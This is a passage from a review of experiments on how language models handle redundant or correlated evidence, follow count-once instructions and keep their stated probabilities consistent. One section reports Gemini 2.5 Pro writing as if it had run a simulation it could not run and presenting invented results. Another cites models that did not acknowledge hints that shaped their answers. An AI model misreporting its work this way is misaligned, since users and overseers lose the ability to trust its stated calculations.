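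Outside this simple set-up, later documents from one source often contain different facts, which are lost if a rule keeps only the first document. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured how much additional text from the same source influences four small open-weight models. They started with one 40-word passage in favour of an answer and added three more passages from the same document, all within one record. The additional text raised the model's likelihood for that answer, relative to one alternative, by 3 to 30 percentage points. When the four passages came from different sources, merging them into a single record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points, although the words hadn't changed. The results show that combining or dropping records can remove a good deal of the evidence's weight, but not whether it should, because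 the right amount of influence is unknown.

### Compliance and accuracy

Shao and colleagues then gave each model the same cases with the instruction added. They counted an answer as compliant if it was within 0.1 percentage points of the rule's answer. In the table, the gain is how much the instruction reduced the mismatch, so a negative number means the instruction made the answers worse.

| Model | Compliant answers (of 2,976) | Gain at correlation 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 1 |
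|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,976 | −0.0440 | −0.0228 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,976 | −0.0441 | −0.0230 | −0.0123 | 0.0000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,805 | −0.0295 | −0.0066 | 0.0095 | 0.0302 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 686 | 0.0140 | 0.0022 | 0.0047 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 169 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 | 0.0299 | 0.0778 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13 | −0.0255 | −0.0008 | 0.0125 | 0.0429 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction every time. Their answers had been exact before, so switching to the rule's answers gave them a loss equal to the rule's mismatch at each correlation level. At zero correlation, that mismatch was 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points. If the models had to turn their probabilities into yes-or-no decisions, the instruction would have raised their error rate by about seven percentage points.

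Perfect compliance is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction specified the whole calculation. A model that reasons will usually follow such an instruction. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, all 500 answers given after reasoning matched the probability the instruction specified. Opus and Sol were given the correlation and could have worked out that the rule was wrong, but they followed it, as most users who write such an instruction would probably expect.

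Haiku followed the instruction in 94% of cases, so its instructed answers were about as accurate as the rule at each level. As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, Haiku's mismatch without the instruction rose from 0.014 to 0.031, while the rule's fell from 0.044 to zero. The instruction therefore made Haiku less accurate at low correlations, where the rule's mismatch was larger than the one from Haiku's own over-counting, and more accurate at high correlations. The change happened somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

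At full redundancy, Haiku gave the exact answer in 729 of 744 cases with the instruction and 418 without it. It could therefore match reports to their sources, find the earliest from each source and combine those two reports with the prior. Without the instruction, it often failed to infer from a stated correlation of 1 and a garbling rate of zero that the later reports had no weight.

Luna's answers improved at zero correlation even though it rarely complied with the rule. At that level it matched the rule's answer in 165 of 744 cases, but in 164 of these the rule's answer was the prior, which Luna tended to state anyway. When the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna matched it in 1 of 415 cases.

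Luna improved because its answers without the instruction were so poor. Their mismatch was 0.079, so almost any movement in the direction of the evidence would help, and with the instruction Luna repeated the prior less often. Its mismatch fell to 0.065, which is still not far from the 0.075 it would get by ignoring the reports. At the other three correlations, its gains were small enough to be due to chance.

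The relation between compliance and accuracy follows from some simple algebra. Let b be the exact posterior, f the rule's answer and q the model's answer with the instruction. The model's distance from b is its distance from the rule plus the rule's distance from b, so squaring and averaging gives

average of (q − b)² = average of (f − b)² + average of (q − f)² + 2 × average of (q − f)(f − b)

The first term on the right is the rule's mismatch, and the second measures how far the model's estimate is from the rule's. The third is negative when the model's estimate differs from the rule's in the direction of the exact posterior, and positive when it differs in the opposite direction.

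Suppose the exact posterior is 92.2%, the rule gives 77.5% and the model answers 80%. The rule's squared error is 0.0217 and the model's squared deviation from the rule is 0.0006, but the third term is −0.0073. The model's mismatch is therefore 0.0150, well below the rule's, because the model's answer deviates slightly from the rule toward the exact posterior.

For Luna at zero correlation, the three terms are 0.0441, 0.0341 and −0.0134, which add up to 0.0648. Luna's deviations were large and tended to point towards the exact posterior, but full compliance would have given a smaller mismatch of 0.0441. For Opus and Sol, the second and third terms were practically zero.

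At zero correlation, Qwen's mismatch without the instruction was 0.036, already lower than if it had followed the rule exactly. With the instruction, it fell to 0.033. At full redundancy, the instruction cut Qwen's mismatch from 0.097 to 0.019, though Qwen seldom gave the rule's exact answer. Gemma's mismatch at full redundancy fell from 0.084 to 0.041, a large improvement but still worse than always stating the prior.

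A developer who checks only whether a model obeys a count-once instruction would therefore rank these models in the wrong order. Among the commercial models at zero correlation, Opus and Sol rank highest for compliance, followed by Haiku and then Luna, but the order for gain is the reverse. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a weighting principle affected models differently. According to Shao and colleagues' summary of *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, the same piece of evidence can improve a weaker model's answers and harm a stronger one's.

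### Grouping the reports and warning about copies

Two milder changes to the prompt kept all of the evidence. One listed the same six reports under source headings instead of in order of arrival. The other added the note mentioned earlier, that copies add nothing while new reports may add something, and warned against both over-counting and under-counting.

The second registered test examined whether grouping helped more when reports were fully redundant than when they were independent, as the researchers expected. For the four commercial models, the difference between the two gains was 0.0004, with an interval from −0.0023 to 0.0031, so any such effect must be very small on average. Grouping had larger effects on the open-weight models, but in opposite directions. With fully redundant reports, it reduced Qwen's mismatch from 0.097 to 0.062 and raised Gemma's from 0.084 to 0.166. Source headings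 evidently don't have a reliable effect of their own.

The note reduced Haiku's mismatch by only 0.003 when the reports were fully redundant, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. This fits the earlier clue that Haiku has trouble working out the right discount, since the note calls for that discount without giving it. But the note left Opus's and Sol's exact answers intact in all but a few cases, while the count-once instruction made them wrong whenever the reports were not fully redundant.

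### Dependence described in words

People who paste reports into a chat window don't know the correlation between them and can at best say that the reports depend on one another heavily or only a little. After seeing the main results, Shao and colleagues ran an exploratory version on 998 of the cases, in which they replaced the numbers with the four verbal levels of dependence mentioned earlier (low, moderate, high and very high).

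With the numbers disclosed, Opus and Sol both gave the full-information answer in all 998 cases. Without those numbers, Opus gave it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. The other answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because nobody could derive a correlation of exactly 0.3 from the word "moderate".

The counts may overstate the models' accuracy. In 276 of the cases, the two sources' reports cancel out, so the correct answer is the prior whatever the correlation between them. Each model stated the prior exactly 276 times, presumably in these cases. That leaves 43 matches for Opus and 159 for Sol in the 722 cases where the reports favoured one side.

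The fitted weights are more informative because they show whether stronger wording led to a larger discount. For an agreeing source, Opus's weight fell from 1.857 at the second level to 1.358 at the third, and Sol's fell from 1.714 to 1.234. The exact weights for the hidden correlations at those levels are 1.702 and 1.274. Both models apparently treated the wording as implying correlations close to the ones the researchers had in mind.

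Opus's two weights are also close to 1.875 and 1.364, which the formula for normally distributed errors gives for correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. This may be a coincidence, because Opus had to guess the correlation as well as choose a method.

Haiku's weight changed only from 2.279 to 2.204, which could be due to chance. Luna's weights were about 0.3 at both levels. Neither model had used the correlation reliably when it was given as a number, so there is little reason to think the wording caused these results.

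This version is closer to ordinary use, but the prompt still described the two-stage process, named each report's source and gave its reliability. In most real questions, a model would have to infer all of these from the text.

### Answers without written working

The second exploratory version used the same numbers and changed only the final instruction, which now told the commercial models to give only the answer, without showing their reasoning. The open-weight models had received this instruction from the start.

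Haiku's average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 of the 998 cases. Sol could still reason before it replied, and it gave the exact answer in 996 of 997 usable replies. Haiku's earlier accuracy therefore seems to have depended on working through the problem in its reply. The researchers ran this version after the main one, so a change in the service in between could also have contributed, but that would hardly explain a fall this large.

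Haiku became less precise at every kind of calculation when it answered without writing out its working, but it did not become more prone to over-counting. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, removing the working did not clearly change how much weight Haiku gave to an agreeing source.

This within-model comparison is useful because the main experiment can't separate the effect of a model's quality from the effect of its reasoning setting. The two models that reasoned were also the larger and more expensive ones in their families. Haiku with its thinking mode on might have matched Opus, and Opus without reasoning might have over-counted like Haiku. To find out, researchers would need to run each model at several settings.

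*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) examines model size and reasoning effort separately, and reports in its subtitle that size helps but extra reasoning doesn't always. It also cites an earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, on which changing the reasoning effort made little difference to the estimates of six leading models. Those tasks ask a model to estimate unknown quantities from what it has learned, and more reasoning can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. Shao and colleagues' cases include every fact needed and require only a calculation, so reasoning can help much more.

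Shao and colleagues also never asked a model which reports shared a source or whether the later ones added anything. They scored only the final number. When Haiku gave redundant reports nearly triple their proper weight, it may have failed to identify them as redundant from the parameters, or it may have identified them but not adjusted its estimate accordingly. The replies in which Haiku wrote out its working might show which happened, but the researchers didn't analyse them for this purpose.

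## Does the number follow the reasoning written in the same reply?

The experiments on shared sources didn't compare a model's written reasoning with the number in the same reply. Studies of other probability problems did, and researchers have also rewritten a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

### Five steps from a remark to a number

To give the right probability when pieces of evidence share a source, a model has to notice the shared source, decide that the evidence should be discounted, choose by how much, calculate the probability and report it.

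A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed, but the earlier experiments narrow the possibilities because their prompts did some of the steps for the model.

| Prompt | Steps the prompt covers | Where an error can still arise |
|---|---|---|
| Medical trials without a note (Krishna and colleagues) | None | Noticing the shared trial or deciding that it matters |
| Shared origin restated (Zhang and colleagues) | Noticing | Deciding or any later step |
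| Note that reprints count as one source (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*) | Noticing, deciding, choosing the size | Applying the discount |
| Full description of the two-stage process (Shao and colleagues) | Noticing | Deciding or any later step |
| Count-once instruction (Shao and colleagues) | Noticing, deciding, choosing the size | Calculating or reporting |

Claude Haiku 5.5 handled fully redundant reports well when given the count-once instruction, so its over-counting without that instruction probably came from the second or third step. The two small models that ignored the note about reprints failed at a later step, unless they didn't believe the note.

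### Answers that follow a written count

*Same Answer, Different Future* looks at a problem in which the weight of the evidence is just a count. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and the model estimates the chance of heads on the next toss. If every possible chance is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the right answer is

(k+1)/(n+2)

The tosses are independent, so they need no discount. But when new tosses arrive, the model has to weigh them against the old ones, and the correct weight of the old evidence is the number of old tosses.

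The researchers inferred this weight from how far the estimate moved after 16 new tosses. If 12 of the 16 are heads, someone who has already seen 32 heads in 64 tosses should raise their estimate from 50% to 54.9%, while someone who has seen only 8 heads in 16 should raise it to 61.8%.

When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning first, it weighted 64 old tosses as if they were 28 if the prompt listed each toss, and as if they were 107 if the prompt gave only the totals. When it reasoned first, the weights were 63 and 67. Qwen3-32B's weights for the same two prompts were 30 and 23 without reasoning, and 58 and 65 with it.

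The reasoning traces suggest why. Each model added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total in 94% to 99% of its traces. The researchers wrote rules to find the counts and the formula in each trace, and checked the results by hand on 96 traces.

The models' mistakes are the best evidence that the answers came from the written counts. The models sometimes miscounted the heads in a list of 64 tosses. In one trace, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41%, though the true count gives 42%. When a miscount should have changed the answer, the answer matched the written count in 179 of 183 traces for Qwen3.8-27B and 33 of 38 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-122B often counted the same list several times, so the researchers couldn't tell which count its answer used.

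If a model had formed its estimate separately while reading the tosses, the estimate would be unlikely to match the result of a counting mistake to the percentage point. The researchers didn't alter the traces, so this isn't a direct test of cause and effect. But almost every answer was a value that already appeared in the trace, so these models rarely failed at the last step, going from the trace to the answer.

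The traces varied much more when the prompt replaced the old tosses with a claim about the probability of heads, made by a source whose past reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time. The claim came with no tosses to count, so the model had to decide how much weight to give it. The table shows how often each model used each rule. The example column applies the rules to a source with 95% accuracy that claims a 25% chance of heads, followed by 12 heads in 16 tosses.

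| Rule in the trace | Answer in the example | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the new tosses | 72% | 54% | 26% | 43% |
| Mix the claim and the tosses in proportion to the source's accuracy | 27% | 21% | 10% | 47% |
| Update the probability that the source is right | 72% | 18% | 46% | 6% |
| Treat the claim as some number of earlier tosses | Depends on the number | 5% | 17% | 1% |
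| Keep the claim | 25% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The third rule is the most defensible. It gives almost the same answer as the first here because 12 heads in 16 tosses would be very unlikely if the source were right. The 72% assumes that if the source is wrong, every chance of heads is equally likely. A model that mixes the claim and the tosses answers 27% even if its arithmetic is perfect, because the error is in the third step, the choice of weight.

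### Rebuilding a whole calculation

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a harder problem that required them to work out the likelihoods themselves. In their ProteinWorld test, a model identifies an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gives the prior for each protein and the distribution of its attributes. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and a standard formula gives the likelihood. In the hard version, the attributes affect one another and the results are noisy, so the likelihoods have to be estimated by simulation.

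The main test used five invented worlds with eight proteins each, and a model saw the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models gave the true protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did, which also chose its own experiments. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact probabilities in the simple version when they used it, however many results they had seen.

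A smaller example with four proteins shows how large the errors can be. One measurement favoured Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1 and practically ruled out the other two. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%, which is less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it gave the exact answer of 96.7% and 3.3%. It ranked Xylocorein first both times, so the error appeared only in the probabilities.

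In its trace, Gemma listed the relevant figures, calculated the likelihood for each protein and applied Bayes' rule. The errors Filbry and colleagues report on such problems belong to the fourth step, because the models either made arithmetic mistakes or ran out of their reasoning allowance before finishing.

The table shows a stranger failure on the hard version. It compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments with a reference answer that Filbry and colleagues obtained by simulation.

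| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Gemini set the problem up correctly, recognised that the likelihoods had no simple formula and proposed a random simulation. It couldn't run one, but it wrote as if it had and reported invented results. A reader checking only whether each step was sensible would have found nothing wrong until the final numbers. When told not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from the average attribute values and ruled out two proteins that should have had a combined probability of 42%. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program, and its estimates were within 1.4 percentage points of every reference value.

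This example also contains a kind of dependent evidence, because both experiments depend on the same two attributes. If a protein's attributes stay fixed between experiments, the results are dependent even when we know which protein it is. Gemini's program correctly multiplied the two likelihoods for each simulated protein before averaging. Filbry and colleagues' general formula assumes that the results are independent given the protein, but the two answers still agreed closely.

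Filbry and colleagues call their reading of the traces illustrative. It covers two small examples, and for Gemini they saw only Google's summaries of the traces. Not every model invented a simulation. Gemma wrote that it couldn't run code, then approximated instead.

They also checked whether models' probabilities for real future events obeyed three basic rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two wordings of the same question should get the same probability. Anyone who breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

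When each question had its own conversation, the models' estimates broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. When related questions shared a conversation, Gemini's estimates broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one. The test counts any deviation, however small, so these rates don't measure the size of the errors. But they suggest that some of the inconsistency between a recognition answer and an estimate could come from asking for them in separate conversations.

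### Calculations and remarks

A written calculation fits only one answer, while a remark such as "these reports partly overlap" fits a range of answers. This may explain why answers followed the coin counts so closely and why the traces about a source's claim led to such different results. That explanation is an inference, since neither study tested a remark about a shared source.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) fits the same explanation. It compared a forecasting model's answers with and without written reasoning. The confidence the model stated for each question was, on average, about the same either way. When the model had to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions.

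In 1,792 cases, the researchers also removed news articles from the prompt or added distracting material. In 119 of these, the forecast shifted but the reasoning didn't mention the change. Changes in the reasoning text correlated only weakly with changes in the forecast (0.215). Questions about future events rarely allow an exact calculation, so the reasoning probably consisted mostly of remarks rather than calculations. But the coin experiment used a different model and task, so the contrast between the two results could have other causes.

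Comparing answers with and without reasoning can also show whether reasoning makes a model's numbers more consistent with one another. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, made this comparison for more than 20 models, using 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. One prompt asked only for a number from 0 to 100, and another told the model to think step by step first.

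One measure was explaining away. When two causes can produce the same effect and we know the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present should make the other less probable, because the first already accounts for the effect. People lower their estimate of the second cause by only about 10 percentage points. Most models lowered it by more, and step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger in many of them.

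Step-by-step answers also fitted a single causal model better, even on questions the researchers hadn't used to fit it, and irrelevant text in the prompt affected them less. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, too, Haiku was less accurate when it wrote less of its working. But Dettki and colleagues deliberately left the base rates and the strengths of the causes out of their questions, so the questions have no correct answer. They also didn't examine what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether each number followed from the reasoning before it.

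### A reasonable number and a harsh verdict

A model can also give a reasonable probability and then condemn someone else for similar reasoning. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind current models. Vitali and Banaji repeated an experiment that Banaji and two colleagues had run with human participants and published in 2019.

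Each model considered a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated how likely each was to be the pilot, then revised the estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. It also estimated how many pilots and flight attendants do this. The revised probabilities were close to those Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates.

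Later in the same conversation, the model read about Person X, who knew that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. Person X said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and the model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1, compared with 3 or 4 for people.

The airline question was an easy test of updating because a model could do well just by giving a very high number. In 99.0% of GPT-4o's sessions and 95.6% of Claude's, the model put the probability of a flight attendant speaking to air traffic control at zero. That implies an infinite likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule gives 100% whatever the prior. The ratings have a similar problem at the other end of the scale, because Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time, which hides any differences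 in the degree of disapproval.

The contradiction is also less clear than "hypocrisy" implies. In an earlier experiment about a doctor and a nurse, both models said in at least 99% of sessions that nurses never perform surgery. If nurses never do, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery must both be doctors, and Person X is wrong to call the man more likely to be one. The low accuracy ratings therefore fit the models' own figures, although the models didn't always give the 100% that those figures imply. The ratings also came in a later reply about a different case.

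The earlier experiment gives better evidence that a written statement can influence a later number. All 210 of Claude's revised probabilities were 100% when it first stated the percentage of nurses who perform surgery, but their median was 95% when it stated that percentage afterwards. Only the order of the questions differed, so writing down that no nurse performs surgery seems to have led Claude to the only answer that statement allows, just as a count of coin tosses allows only one answer.

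### Changing the reasoning

Changing the reasoning while keeping the question the same tests more directly whether the reasoning influences the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint at the start of a model's reasoning, so that the model continued as if it had written the hint itself. The hint influenced the answers, but the models didn't acknowledge this when asked why their answers had changed.

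*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) swapped whole reasoning traces between two versions of a model from different stages of training. With no reasoning supplied, the versions solved 99% and 98% of the problems. Replacing the earlier version's completed traces with the later version's raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the earlier version and 4 for the later one. So some of the earlier version's traces had apparently led the models to wrong answers on problems they could solve unaided. The answers that followed miscounted coin tosses suggest the same kind of influence.

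One such experiment had a numerical output, though not a probability. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the reasoning of a model that plans movement through a physical space, while keeping its visual input and instructions the same. When the new reasoning was plausible but wrong, the model planned less accurate paths, with an average error of 1.88 metres.

None of these experiments edits a statement about dependent evidence, and a limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no others that do. Existing methods would make such a test straightforward. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with a step that contradicts it and reruns the model from there. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes an intermediate value and works out what the answer should become. It also includes a control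 edit that shouldn't affect the answer because it preserves the meaning.

For dependent evidence, the prompt could give the prior and the reliability from the standard example without saying how the three reports are related. After the model writes a sentence about their relationship, the researcher would replace it with one from the table and delete everything after it, because the model might otherwise copy a probability it had already written there.

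| Sentence placed in the reasoning | Correct answer if all three reports agree | Correct answer if two support the claim and one denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are independent | 86.5% | 65% |
| The reports come from the two-stage process with a correlation of 0.3 | 74.1% | 65% |
| Two of the reports are copies of the third | 65% | Impossible, since copies agree |
| The model's own sentence in other words | No change | No change |

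The last column would detect general caution, since a proper discount leaves the answer for a two-to-one split at 65%.

The prompt has to leave the relationship open, because a model might be right to ignore an edit that contradicts the prompt. The researcher should also run one version in which the model answers immediately after the edit and one in which it continues to reason. The immediate answer measures the influence of the edited sentence itself. The later answer also depends on whether the model accepts the sentence, since further reasoning gives it a chance to notice the change and correct it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) used the second approach, altering the traces of nine models and then letting them resume.

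If changing "independent" to "copies" lowered the answer only from 86.5% to 80%, the change would have had 38% of the effect it should have, measured in log-odds.

A second set of edits could replace the remark "two of the reports are copies" with an explicit weight, such as "together these reports count as one". If the answer followed the explicit weight but hardly changed in response to the remark, the model could apply a discount but failed to work out its size from the remark. If the answer followed neither, the model either failed in the calculation or the final answer, or might not have accepted the inserted text.

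## How much do the estimates move when the evidence stays the same?

A drop from 86.5% to 80% after an edit to a model's reasoning would be weak evidence that the edit had an effect if the model often gave answers that far apart to identical prompts. Comparisons between a shared source and separate sources have the same problem. In the standard example, a correct discount lowers the answer by 12.4 points at a correlation of 0.3 and by 21.5 points when the reports are copies. If resampling, rewording or rearranging the same reports moves the answer as much, one pair of replies isn't enough to tell whether the model discounted anything.

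Averaging many replies reduces random variation but not systematic shifts. If a model gives a higher estimate whenever the strongest report comes last, a thousand replies with the reports in that order will all contain the same error.

### The spread of repeated answers

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. For *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models each question five times at a temperature of 1. The questions were about events such as rain on a random day in England. The answers varied most when they averaged near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, and the larger models' answers varied less.

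Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens and then pulls the result towards 50%. If θ is the underlying probability and β the strength of the pull, then

mean answer = (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

variance of answers = Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)²

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 86.5% produces answers that average 80.4%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and one of 74.1% produces answers that average 70.1%. Averaging more replies would remove the random spread, but the averages would still differ by 10.3 points, while the underlying probabilities differ by 12.4. It is uncertain whether language models work this way, and Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data don't clearly separate this theory from one in which noise corrupts each judgement. The models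 also broke the rules of probability at a temperature of 0, so random word choice can't be the only cause of their inconsistency.

The spread was smaller in a more recent paper, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which tested a forecasting system that assigns a likelihood ratio to each factor it considers. The system ran five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation across runs averaged 4.1 percentage points per question with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4-mini. Two or three of the 50 questions had a standard deviation of 10 points or more. The individual factors were less stable than the final estimates. When the wording of a factor differed between runs, the factor moved the probability in the same direction in only 86% to 88% of cases. These figures are for a whole system, and estimates from single chat replies may vary more.

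The airline experiment by Vitali and Banaji shows how much directly stated probabilities vary. Before receiving any evidence about air traffic control, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that the man was the pilot at 93% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. GPT-4o's estimates averaged 87%, with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 points. Claude's spread is smaller in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale both spreads are roughly 0.55 to 0.65, about the weight of one independent report in the standard example.

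Repeated forecasts can also vary by an amount that matters even when a measure of their agreement is high. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three identical requests for each of 6,075 survey responses and attributed about 96% of the variance in the forecasts to differences between the survey responses. That percentage is reassuring for a study of how forecasts differ across companies. But it depends on how much the cases differ from one another, so a researcher can't tell from it whether one forecast can reveal a change of a few points.

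### How many replies a test needs

Suppose a model discounts correctly, so that its answers average 86.5% for three independent reports and 74.1% for three reports with a correlation of 0.3, and that its replies to each prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each prompt is run once, the difference between the two replies has a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is larger than the 12.4-point difference between the averages. About one time in five, the model would still give the higher answer for the correlated reports.

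If s is the standard deviation of the replies and d the true difference, the number of replies needed for each prompt is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula assumes that the replies vary independently and that the researcher already knows their spread.

| Standard deviation of replies | Replies per prompt to detect a drop from 86.5% to 74.1% |
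|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 |
| 6 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 11 |
| 12 points | 15 |

With the spreads measured above, a few replies are enough to detect this discount, but checking whether it is the right size takes more. With a standard deviation of 10 points, distinguishing 74.1% from 65% takes 19 replies per prompt, because the gap is only about 9 points.

A researcher who can collect 200 replies usually learns more by asking 100 questions once in each version than by asking one question 100 times in each version. Repeats matter little when a model can calculate the answer. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave almost 3,000 exact answers, which would have been very unlikely if their replies had varied much.

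### Different wordings of one question

Rewording a question can change the answer even when the evidence stays the same. In one example from Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027. In another conversation, it gave a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". These estimates are only seven percentage points apart, but on the log-odds scale the difference is slightly larger than that between 65% and 86.5%. With only one answer to each wording, we can't tell how much of the difference the wording caused.

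Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tried to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones in seven current models. The test uses the law of total probability, the averaging rule that models often broke in Yamin and colleagues' study of patients. One question asks whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper that may be careful or careless has reported that it won't. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%, and the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

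0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the average calculated from its other answers. It asked some questions in three wordings. If the gaps for one question are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the answers are unstable but show no lasting inconsistency. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the answers are equally unstable, but the gap persists around 0.3. Potash estimates the persistent part by squaring the average gap and subtracting a third of the variance between wordings, because the average of three gaps still contains some noise.

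| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings, figures given | Variation between wordings, words only | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
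| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

When the prompt described the evidence with words such as "usually" instead of figures, Haiku's gap varied between wordings by almost 0.80 in log-odds, which is the size of the drop from 86.5% to 74.1%. Opus was very stable with figures but much less stable with words. Results from fully specified problems therefore probably understate how much answers vary in ordinary use.

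These numbers don't apply directly to a single stated probability, because each gap combines at least five answers and one answer probably varies less than a gap does. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the variation between wordings includes ordinary sampling variation.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but according to Potash, GLM's inconsistency is mostly instability that averaging would reduce, while Gemini's would remain. The estimates differ in that direction, but their intervals overlap a good deal. The part that averaging wouldn't remove varied from question to question, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers wouldn't remove it either.

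In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Researchers can use a large gap as a warning sign even when they don't know the exact posterior.

None of Potash's questions asks about copies or the correlation between reports, but the same check works for the two-stage process. After three agreeing reports at a correlation of 0.3, the probability that the source itself believes the claim is 98.5%. The claim is true with probability 74.9% if the source believes it and 25.1% if it doesn't, so the total is

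0.985 × 74.9% + 0.015 × 25.1% = 74.1%

If a model gives these three figures correctly but answers 86.5% when asked directly, it has supplied enough information to discount the reports, but its direct answer doesn't discount them. The researcher would have to repeat all four questions to rule out chance.

When the direct and combined estimates disagree, it isn't clear which to trust. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly divided a population into two smaller groups, asked models for an estimate for each group and combined the answers. The models widely violated the law of total probability. When they answered as members of the groups, the combined estimates often matched data from real people better than a direct estimate for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy. But in Potash's experiment, the combined answer was closer to the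 truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The tasks differ, since Wolf and colleagues' models could draw on what they had learned about each group, while Potash's had to work out a hidden fact from the records in the prompt.

### One source in four records

The layout of a prompt can also change while its content stays the same. Search tools often cut documents into pieces before passing them to a model, and the number of pieces is not evidence for or against a claim. Liu and colleagues measured how much that number affects models' estimates, using 66 debatable claims, 138 contested questions and the four small open-weight models from their experiment on additional text.

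Their main test used 160 words from one document that supported one side, presented either as a single record or, in the same order, as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the document raised its influence by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. The losses in the merging test described earlier were about as large.

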